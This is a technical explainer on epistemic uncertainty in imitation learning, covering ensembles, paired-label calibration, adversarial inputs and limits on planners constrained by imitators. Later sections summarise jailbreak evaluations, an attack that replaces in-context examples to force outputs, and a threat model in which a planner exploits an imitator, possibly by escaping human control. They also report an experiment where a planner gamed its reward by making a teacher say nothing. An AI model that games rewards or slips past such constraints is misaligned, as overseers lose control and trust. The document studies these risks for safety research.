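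*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes more generally that no loss function seems to reward honest epistemic uncertainty in the way log loss rewards accurate probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what the learner knows, so the data contain no correct value to compare it with. The 2022 paper suggests that learning it requires a prior. The cautious imitator has one, but must assume realizability.

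A newer test has the same problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) groups all inputs for which a network reports the same distribution over probabilities, and requires the outcome's frequency in each group to equal the distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs by the mean alone. But a network that labelled every coin-tossing clerk "fixed desk, unknown which" and every fixed-desk clerk "fair coin" would still pass, since half of the forms in each group go to desk A.

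### What a second outcome adds

Two forms from each clerk show the difference. Coin-tossing clerks produce AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, while fixed-desk clerks produce only AA and BB. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by training a network on two independent answers to each question. The network predicts both, and is given the first answer before it predicts the second. If it has already learned the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help. Otherwise, the first answer changes its prediction, and the size of the change measures how much it had left to learn.

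Let p(A) be the probability the network gives to A, and p(A | A) its probability for A after seeing that the other answer was A. The epistemic variance, which is the expected squared distance between the network's probability and the true one, is

p(A) · (p(A | A) − p(A)).

This quantity is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the coin-tossing clerk and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the fixed-desk clerk. For the mixture over three rates after AABAA, it is 0.666 × (0.702 − 0.666) = 0.024, which equals the variance of the clerk's rate under the posterior weights. A network that predicts sequences well therefore already contains some information about its epistemic uncertainty, if its training sequences include repeated choices by the same source.

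Johnson and colleagues prove that predicting pairs with calibrated probabilities is equivalent to giving calibrated probabilities and correct epistemic variances. They also prove a guarantee similar to the cautious imitator's. Let C be p(y) / p(y | y) for an answer y that the network has sampled. On average, the probability that the true source would never give this answer is at most 1 − C. For the fixed-desk clerk, 1 − C is 0.5, which is also the probability of choosing the wrong desk. A system that answers only when 1 − C is below 0.05 would give answers the source never gives at most 5% of the time.

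The guarantee for a network that predicts pairs requires those predictions to be calibrated, and it holds on average over all the situations that the network cannot distinguish. The cautious imitator's guarantee holds at every step with high probability, but only if its hypothesis class contains the true demonstrator.

When an outcome has only two values, Johnson and colleagues' method does not require the network to be calibrated. They use held-out pairs to correct the network's estimated variance, then compute an interval that contains the true probability for a chosen share of inputs. In one demonstration with a million pairs, their settings give a 95% interval that extends about 9 percentage points in each direction even where the network's estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, assuming its estimates need no correction. An interval this wide is useful for deciding whether a prediction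 of 50% is reliable, but it cannot establish that a demonstrator would do something less than once in a million times.

They also trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of π, with later digits appearing less often in training. Many statements are true of any digit, so a statement's low probability does not necessarily mean the network hasn't learned the digit. When they asked about the 2,506th digit, which the network had not learned, C was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.25 for "Sure, that's six". Across 120 sampled statements about each of 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated network, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. The extreme values tended to follow malformed first answers, so the method was least reliable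 on unusual text.

### More labels, and where they come from

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea to any number of labels per input. In its example, a network looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be clear to a doctor but not to the network. Opinions from two independent doctors on many such scans distinguish these cases.

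Their networks output a mixture of probability distributions. They call a network higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the mixture of true distributions over all inputs that receive the same output. In the ambiguous case the true mixture is a single 50% prediction, and in the other case it is half 0% and half 100%. They prove that for such a network, the expected entropy equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to their mean. The proof makes no assumption about how the data are generated.

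With k labels per input, a network can get within m/(2√k) of this ideal, where m is the number of possible outcomes. Two labels are enough for many purposes. If we measure aleatoric uncertainty by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome, its average over a group is twice the rate at which pairs of labels disagree.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained a network on ordinary single labels, sorted the photographs into 100 groups by its predictions, and used half the photographs to learn the mixture for each group. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as the number of labels per photograph rose well beyond two. Photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-ups, which people recognized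 easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

The data requirement grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. To learn the mixture to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4,100 pairs per group for two outcomes and about 700 billion for a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens. These figures are upper bounds on the number needed, but they show that nobody can simply apply the method to next-token prediction.

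Collecting two independent outcomes may also be impossible. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. Likewise, each history an imitator sees occurs only once if its environment never resets. Asking the same person twice doesn't give independent answers, because people remember what they said. Two people would give independent answers, but the demonstrator would then be a population, and differences between its members would count as randomness.

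Paired labels can also check a network that reports uncertainty in some other way. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) use them, for questions with two possible answers, to measure how far a reported variance is from the true one and to correct it. They first add a little random noise to the network's output, because without smoothing the measurement may not improve with more data. The measurement error then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better.

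Correction applies to groups of situations, which limits its value for rare dangers. Suppose a network treats 10,000 driving situations as identical, and the human driver always brakes in one of them and never in the others. A perfectly corrected network gives all 10,000 the same braking probability of 0.0001 and the same variance of about 0.0001. Both numbers are right for the group, but an imitator that relied on them would almost certainly fail to brake in the one situation where the human always does.

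### Substitutes for a posterior

Most systems that estimate epistemic uncertainty don't use paired data. They produce several predictions and treat the spread as a measure of disagreement among hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues compared some of these methods with their own on CIFAR-10H. Many people labelled each photograph in that dataset, so Johnson and colleagues could calculate how far each network's probabilities were from the true proportions. A good method reports a variance close to the squared error. They also made a harder version of the dataset by scrambling the centre of each image and adding extra classes.

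| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP (approximate posterior) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epistemic neural network | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

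To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same architecture several times on the same data from different random starting points. *JUCAL* (2026) calls the uncertainty aleatoric if every member spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and epistemic if each member is certain but they choose different answers. It rescales the two components separately to make them more accurate. Rescaling can't help where the members agree on a wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to enlarge.

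In the table, the ensemble's variance was the same for both versions of the task, although its error almost tripled. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain how this can happen. Retraining from different starting points shows how much the result depends on the randomness of training, but not how much it depends on which data the developers happened to collect. It also misses systematic errors that every member makes, such as those due to regularization, which discourages a network from fitting complicated functions.

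They demonstrated the problem with an ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. The members all failed to fit the oscillations but agreed, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. They modeled their errors as noise, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high. This is the more dangerous mistake for an imitator. If a driver always steers 10 degrees left at some bend and every network predicts 7, the networks can learn to model the driver as random, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the imitator would then steer at random when it should have asked for help.

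The opposite confusion also occurs. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes results in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers just as well as the aleatoric ones. It concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly.

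A more directly Bayesian method draws several settings of a network's parameters from an approximate posterior and compares their predictions. SNGP does something similar with less computation by approximating a Gaussian process at the end of the network. Its estimate of its own error on the ordinary photographs was about a tenth of the actual error. Even a large amount of data doesn't help if the prior is wrong. Johnson and colleagues trained a Gaussian process whose prior left out the true function, and it settled on a confident but incorrect answer. Jiménez and colleagues also cite work in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed as the networks got larger, contrary to theoretical expectations.

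An epistemic neural network replaces many separately trained networks with one that takes an extra input, called the index. Its prediction can vary with the index. For each index, developers add a fixed random function to the output, then train the network to fit the data whatever the index is. Near the data, the network learns to cancel the random functions, so the predictions agree. Far from the data, training hasn't taught it to cancel them, so the predictions should spread out.

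This depends on the choice of random functions. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on a curve with clusters of data separated by gaps. An ensemble of ten networks and an epistemic network of the standard design both lost their uncertainty in the gaps. The standard design's fixed functions are small random networks, which were almost straight lines, and a network that learns to cancel a straight line at both ends of a gap also cancels it in the middle. Replacing the small networks with random waves preserved the uncertainty, which grew with distance from the data. But the designer has to choose the wavelength, which determines how quickly uncertainty grows, so the method depends on the designer being right about which inputs are similar.

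**Repeated prompting of language models.** Developers ask a model the same question many times, group answers with the same meaning, and treat a wide spread as a sign of ignorance. Repeated samples only estimate the probabilities the model already outputs. Asked about the coin-tossing clerk and the fixed-desk clerk, a model would name each desk half the time in both cases. In the π experiment, "even" and "six" may both be true, so grouping answers by meaning leaves some harmless variety. Filtering by C let more answers through, with fewer errors, than filtering by the size of these groups.

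*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) takes probabilities directly from a language model and compares them with an exact posterior over the possible states of a scientific problem. The entropy of the model's raw probabilities for the candidate words was uncorrelated with the entropy of the exact posterior (−0.001). After calibration, the correlation was 0.742. Rewording a question had little effect on the result, but changing the order of the evidence did affect it. So a language model's probabilities can contain useful information about what it doesn't know, but extracting it here required an exact posterior for comparison, which nobody has for human demonstrators.

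### Five networks under the top-set rule

The cautious imitator would be much easier to build if a handful of networks could replace its top set, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible. The table illustrates their worry with five networks and one clerk, in a case where desk B destroys forms. It takes the lowest probability the networks give each desk and assigns the remaining probability to a query. With two possible actions, the probability of a query is the difference between the highest and lowest of the five predictions for either desk.

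| Situation | Five predictions for desk B | Clerk's true probability of B | Query probability | Chance that the form goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All close to the truth | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.505 |
| One close to the truth | 0.01, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.019 |
| All wrong together | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.851 |

Because the rule takes the lowest probability instead of measuring the spread, one accurate network can protect the form even when the other four are badly wrong. If 99 networks gave desk B a probability of 0.9 and one gave it 0.01, the standard deviation would be only 0.09. A system that queried only when the standard deviation exceeded 0.1 would not query, while the top-set rule would query 89% of the time.

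When all five networks are wrong together, the imitator destroys the form 85 times as often as the clerk would and asks for help only one time in ten. The networks' output would look the same if the clerk really did prefer desk B.

How often all five networks are badly wrong at once depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose each one is badly wrong in 10% of situations. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in one situation in 100,000. If half of each network's errors came from situations that mislead every network, all five would be wrong in 5% of situations.

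The CIFAR-10H results show how much error the eight networks share. For any ensemble, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their averaged prediction plus the variance among their predictions. For these networks, that sum is 0.053 + 0.014 = 0.067, close to the 0.065 that Johnson and colleagues measured for single networks. If the errors had been independent, averaging eight predictions would have reduced the error to about 0.008. An error of 0.053 implies a correlation of about 0.76 between the errors of any two networks. On the harder version, where the networks made more errors, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.9.

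These figures come from one small image task and one architecture, and they describe average errors rather than the rare ones that matter most for safety. But an imitator that relies on an ensemble needs its members to disagree most where they are most often wrong, and on the harder task the disagreement did not increase.

### Handing over when the networks disagree

Robotics researchers have nevertheless used disagreement to decide when an imitator should ask for help. Much of this work builds on DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels every state the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on the enlarged data set. This labelling takes a lot of the expert's time. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trained several networks and let the learner act only when their outputs varied little and their average was close to the expert's action.

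*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes later versions. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when an ensemble disagrees, which the method uses as a sign of novelty, or when a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task is low. The estimate gives some protection when the networks agree on a mistake, because it may still be low if the task is going badly. But it is learned too, and the survey notes that the method depends on the quality of both signals. HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over and learns a safety threshold from an uncertainty estimate, though this requires somebody to watch the robot. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from held-out data, to decide when to query.

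Designers control how often the robot asks in all the systems with a threshold. The cautious imitator has no threshold on disagreement, and its query rate follows from the hypotheses and α. A threshold keeps the number of queries manageable, but there is then no proof that the robot will rarely do what the demonstrator would almost never do.

Many robot learners also output a single action instead of a probability for each possible action, and they are commonly trained to minimize the squared distance from the expert's action. Suppose an expert avoids a tree by steering 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. Steering straight ahead minimizes the average squared error, so with enough data every network in an ensemble learns to drive at the tree. Because the networks agree, a system that asks for help only when they disagree would not ask.

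Johnson and colleagues tested their method on an imitation task in which an expert has to reach a goal and can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. One patch of ice, in a different place each time, is unsafe. The expert always knows where it is, but the network sees it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the network to cross at random whenever the patch is hidden. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks would probably miss this danger, since every member lacks the same information and would learn the same average of the expert's routes.

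They trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on pairs of demonstrations that shared the same unsafe patch. The trained model rejected any route for which C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. It crossed the lake as the expert would when the patch was visible, but when the patch was hidden it rejected the routes across the ice and went around the lake. It did this without a query, and its training data contained no accidents. The result depends on having two demonstrations for each hidden danger, which is easy to arrange in a simulated lake but much harder for a human demonstrator at work.

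## Adversarial inputs and unfamiliar situations

Johnson and colleagues trained their network on the kind of hidden danger that it later met on the ice. Deployed imitators also face situations unlike their training data, and people who search for inputs that make them fail. A planner that must stay close to an imitator poses a separate danger, because it may find harmful actions that the imitator has not ruled out. An exact Bayes mixture gives some protection against hostile inputs as long as it keeps learning, but very little against such a planner.

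### A bound for every sequence

Dominance holds even if an opponent who has studied the imitator chooses every observation it receives. Given those observations, the mixture assigns the demonstrator's actions at least w times the probability that any one hypothesis assigns them, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The mixture's total log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* derives the same bound for data compression, where the excess is the number of extra bits in the compressed file.

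Suppose a clerk follows a fixed rule that has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the opponent picks the forms. The true hypothesis predicts every choice with certainty, so its log loss is zero and the mixture's total log loss is at most 20 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the clerk's actual choice a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. It can give the actual choice a probability below one in a thousand at most twice. If the clerk sometimes acts at random, the 20-bit limit applies to the total KL divergence from the clerk to the mixture, averaged over the clerk's choices.

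The bound limits the mixture's loss only relative to the hypotheses in its class. If the opponent also replaces the clerk and always chooses the desk that the mixture considers less likely, the mixture over rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 loses at least one bit on every form. The 0.5 hypothesis also loses one bit on every form, and because its prior weight is one half, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's total by more than one bit.

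Some excess is unavoidable for any predictor. If we give each of the 32 possible records of five forms the highest probability that any of the three hypotheses gives it, these numbers add up to 2.10, but a predictor's probabilities can add up to at most 1. So for every predictor there is some record on which it loses at least log₂ 2.10 = 1.07 bits more than the best hypothesis for that record. The mixture's largest excess is 1.75 bits, when all five forms go to the same desk. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi study the smallest achievable worst-case excess for general classes of predictors and relate it to how spread out the class is, as measured by a metric.

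The bound still limits only the total error, so the opponent can concentrate all the error it permits on one decision. The mixture's prediction improves only if the mixture is then updated on what the demonstrator would have done. Without that update, the opponent can present the same input again and get the same error.

### What a low average loss leaves open

A trained network with fixed parameters is in much the same position as the mixture that acts alone. It can learn from the text in its context, but in ordinary use that text rarely includes the demonstrator's corrections, and any corrections it does include have no effect after the conversation ends. Even an exact mixture, if restarted for each conversation, could incur up to log₂(1/w) extra bits of loss each time, so its total loss could grow with the number of conversations.

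The network also lacks the mixture's bound on each sequence, because training controls only the average error. As in the rare-prefix construction, a network with a tiny approximation gap can still make many errors in a row on rare inputs, and an opponent can search for those inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens, so almost none can have appeared in any training set.

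The training loss does not constrain a model's predictions for situations that never occur in training. Suwandi gives an example with two actions, one of which the training policy always takes. The other action would earn a reward nine times in ten, but the model predicts one time in ten. The approximation gap is exactly zero because the training data never include that action.

In other unfamiliar situations, a network copies the Bayes predictor's errors, as in Feder and Urbanke's test with scrambled labels. At an easier setting than the one described earlier, the exact predictor's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 1.039 bits per token and the network's was 1.040. The match was worse early in the sequence: after 32 tokens at the harder setting, a two-layer network lost 0.209 bits per token more than the exact predictor, and four-layer networks lost 0.062 more. An unfamiliar source can therefore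 cause errors from the mixture's assumptions and further errors from the network's approximation of the mixture.

### Altering the examples in a prompt

An attacker can also tamper with the evidence from which a network learns in context. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies this using prompts of 40 examples, each consisting of 20 numbers, called features, and a label. The label is a weighted sum of the features, with hidden weights that differ from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict the label for a new list of features. The labels contain no noise, so any 20 typical examples determine the weights exactly. The attacker may replace a few examples to try to make the network output a particular wrong number.

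Anwar and colleagues proved that replacing any single example in the prompt of a simplified one-layer transformer can force any output, at every stage of training. Earlier work showed that this network learns to take one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, a method that predicts well on ordinary prompts but does not detect outliers. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such data, has a similar weakness because its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so a large enough change to one label can move the prediction to any value.

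The same kind of attack worked on standard eight-layer transformers, with results averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training runs. Replacing the features of one example usually brought the output close to the attacker's target, while attacks that changed only labels generally needed several examples. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust. Longer prompts did when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion.

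The every-sequence bound does not help here, even for an exact mixture over the training sources. Every source follows an exact linear rule, so each gives a prompt with a false label zero probability and has infinite loss on it. The bound limits the mixture's loss to a few bits more than a source's loss, so it guarantees nothing when every source's loss is infinite. A mixture would need hypotheses in which some examples are false, and training on altered prompts is one way to add them. Anwar and colleagues found that such training made the networks much harder to manipulate. Networks trained against changes to three examples also resisted changes to seven, and adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. It reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts only slightly when the attacks changed features, and somewhat more when they changed labels.

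Anwar and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one network works on another. Attacks transferred well between small networks with three or six layers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks also transferred poorly between least squares and transformers. The researchers conclude that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary prompts may use different methods, but they did not examine the networks' internal workings, and they warn that the task is simple. The poor transfer between large networks is mildly encouraging for an ensemble under the top-set rule, because an input that forces one large network to a chosen answer will often leave the others with different answers, which would trigger a query. But an attacker who knew about the ensemble could look for an input that misleads all its members at once, and the transfer tests did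 not cover that case.

### Attacks on language models

Research on adversarial inputs to language models mostly concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. These safeguards come largely from post-training and added filters, so the results do not measure how well a model imitates a demonstrator. They do show that a model can score well on a fixed test and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail.

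In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and spent considerable resources improving the attacks. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The defences had not changed, so the earlier success rates were low because the test attacks were weak.

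Some systems have since become harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, but finding them now takes more expert time for certain models and categories of request, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not withstand the attacks. The cost of reliably breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four.

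OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find the remaining weaknesses. Such work can make a model much harder to attack, but it does not bound the probability of failure on the worst input, as a guarantee against a determined opponent would have to.

### Optimizing against an exact imitator

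Better prediction would reduce all these errors, but it would not make it safe to use an imitator to constrain a planner. Cohen and colleagues prove this even for Solomonoff induction, the best predictor of all.

Developers often train a planner to maximize reward while limiting its KL divergence from a pretrained imitator. A planner close to the imitator need not be close to the demonstrator, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. In the earlier button example, a planner that copied the imitator exactly would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

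Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns a planner in an unfamiliar situation. The mixture ξ has observed a history h, which begins with the actions of trusted people. An event E, meaning any condition that a program can check in the history, then occurs for the first time. Let U be the program that calculates the planner's reward, and let v be any target below the highest reward that a planner could expect under the mixture's own predictions of the world. The theorem says that some policy π has an expected reward above v and

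KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits,

where K is again the length of the shortest program and d is a small constant. The demonstrator's conduct does not appear in the bound.

A clerk who has only ever handled white forms can illustrate the proof. Let E be the event that the first blue form arrives.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected reward above v.
2. For every hypothesis ν, construct a twin that predicts exactly as ν does until E occurs and then follows the policy from step 1. The twin's program is longer than ν's by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so its prior weight is at least 2⁻ᐞ times that of ν.
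3. On white forms, each hypothesis and its twin make identical predictions, so the data never change the ratio of their weights. After a million white forms, the twins still have at least 2⁻ᐞ of the total posterior weight.
4. When the blue form arrives, the twins all follow the reward-seeking policy. The mixture therefore gives every course of action at least 2⁻ᐞ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the KL divergence from the policy to the mixture is at most Δ bits.

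The last step is dominance again. The property that limits the mixture's prediction errors also prevents it from ruling out the twins.

If Δ is 100, an imitator that samples its own actions will almost certainly never behave like the twins, since their guaranteed share of the weight is about 10⁻³⁰. A planner with a budget of 100 bits, however, can behave like them every time. A planner with 10 bits can do so one time in ten by choosing at random between the reward-seeking policy and plain imitation. A planner can also save its budget by imitating perfectly until the event occurs. Even a limit of 0.001 bits per token allows 1,000 bits over a million tokens.

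The bound is strong only if its terms are small. A program that adds up rewards is very short, and many first-time events have short descriptions. The last term is harder to interpret. The search in step 1 can only approximate expected rewards from below, so it needs a target value at which to stop. Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be adjusted to make this target simple. A rough count suggests about 60 bits are enough to specify it, even if the mixture's log loss on the whole history is a trillion bits. About 50 of those bits give the target's order of magnitude, and the rest bring it to within 1% of the optimum.

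Whether the policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues think it fairly plausible that a capable planner could secure the maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. If that is false, the theorem has little bearing on safety. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can compute. They argue that a problem for extremely careful and open-minded reasoning is a reason for concern about systems that come closer to such reasoning, and they advise against using an approximation to ideal Bayesian imitation to limit a planner. The cautious imitator avoids the problem in theory because it never gives an action more probability than the true hypothesis does.

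Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the planner raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for reward, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. In that case, a limit of 1% would let the planner spend up to 1% of its probability on something the demonstrator never does, which any finite limit on KL divergence would rule out.

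### How slowly simple new events run out

More data from the demonstrator helps, because a planner can no longer use an event once it has happened, but Proposition 2 shows that it helps extremely slowly. As time t increases, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened but will happen later eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log t or log log t.

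The proof uses the event "the time is now T", which happens only once and is about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so however long the record is, there is always a future step that can be described simply. After a billion steps, for example, steps 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ are still to come.

This proof is cause for concern because ordinary life provides many new events besides moments like step 10¹⁰⁰, which no planner will reach. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing that happened in that person's second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets. These examples suggest that the safe budget rises slowly in practice too, but they do not show how slowly.

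### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained a planner against Mixtral, an open language model with only pretraining. The planner wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the planner received a reward between 0 and 1 based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

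Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning such a penalty. Once the planner found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so prevented it from learning anything. They instead built the planner so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

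With a budget of 20 nats, the planner learned to have the teacher say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The teacher's silence was unlikely at first, so the planner used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The planner also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more replies and collect more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for complete silence, but the planner used nearly all of it moving towards silence, with moderate success.

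Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the first of each pair, with margins of error of up to about five percentage points.

| Pair | First is better | First is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat planner | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat planner | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat planner and 20-nat planner | 82.3% | 85.7% |

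The judge was a fairly weak model, but the margins are wide and the silence is obvious in the transcripts. The results come from three training runs with 20 nats and three with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its planner had not learned to earn much reward, so the results cover only planners that optimized successfully.

With a budget of 10 nats, a planner can reliably do what the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to a student. If they are right, the planner's behavior was further from that of real teachers than from Mixtral's, but they did not count conversations to check.

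Cohen and colleagues also retrained the planners on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. This did not make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore recommend that developers track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

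The experiment supports three steps of the argument. Mixtral gave some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever show, the planner exploited that probability, and the behaviour it found was simple. Cohen and colleagues say they did not test the remaining step, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it is simple whatever the reward. The planner also switched to silence in an ordinary conversation, with no unprecedented event, so the experiment did not test the situation the theorem describes. Cohen and colleagues add that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to validate the theory directly.

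## Measuring how far a trained imitator is from its human demonstrators

Cohen and colleagues did not measure how far Mixtral was from its human demonstrators before the planner began to exploit it. That distance is hard to measure for any imitator of people, because the divergence in the theorems depends on both the demonstrator's and the imitator's probabilities, and developers can compute only the imitator's.

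### Why the loss does not reveal the divergence

Developers routinely measure a language model's log loss on human text it has not seen, but this held-out loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence from the human writers to the model. A loss of 3 bits per token could mean 2.99 bits of entropy and 0.01 of divergence, or 2.5 bits of entropy and 0.5 of divergence. When clerks choose between two desks, a researcher could estimate the entropy of their choice by watching many clerks in the same situation. But almost every long text occurs only once, so researchers can't estimate its probability this way.

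In 1951, Claude Shannon proposed an indirect method for estimating the entropy of text. A person reads the start of a passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right, then does the same for each letter that follows. Someone who guessed in the same way could reconstruct the passage from the number of attempts at each letter, so the entropy of those numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. If the person needs one attempt for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%, Shannon's formulas give an upper figure of 0.92 bits per letter and a lower figure of 0.48.

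The lower figure is reliable only if the person tries letters in order of their true probability. A worse guesser needs more attempts, which raises both figures, so the lower one may exceed the true entropy. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) note in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that it is not a direct lower bound on the entropy. An upper bound on the divergence requires such a bound, so the lower figure does not guarantee one.

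Ren and colleagues found that earlier studies had used very few participants (Shannon apparently tested only his wife), and repeated the experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) collects older results, including some from data compression, and *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* extrapolates a much lower value from a compression method. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, had a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits, on 925 stories from Reddit.

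| Method, for English | Estimate (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing experiment | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Two people guessing, in a later study | 1.63 and 1.67 |
| People betting on the next letter | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| 683 people guessing online | 1.22 |
| Data compression | 1.46 |
| Extrapolation from compression | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Loss of Llama-3.3-70B on fiction, at 3 to 4 characters per token | 0.92 to 1.23 |

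The differences are very large by the standards of the theorems. At four characters per token, the gap between 0.7 and 1.22 bits per character is about 2 bits per token, or 2,000 bits over a 1,000-token document. Some of the gap comes from the texts, since fiction, news and poetry are not equally predictable, and some comes from the methods.

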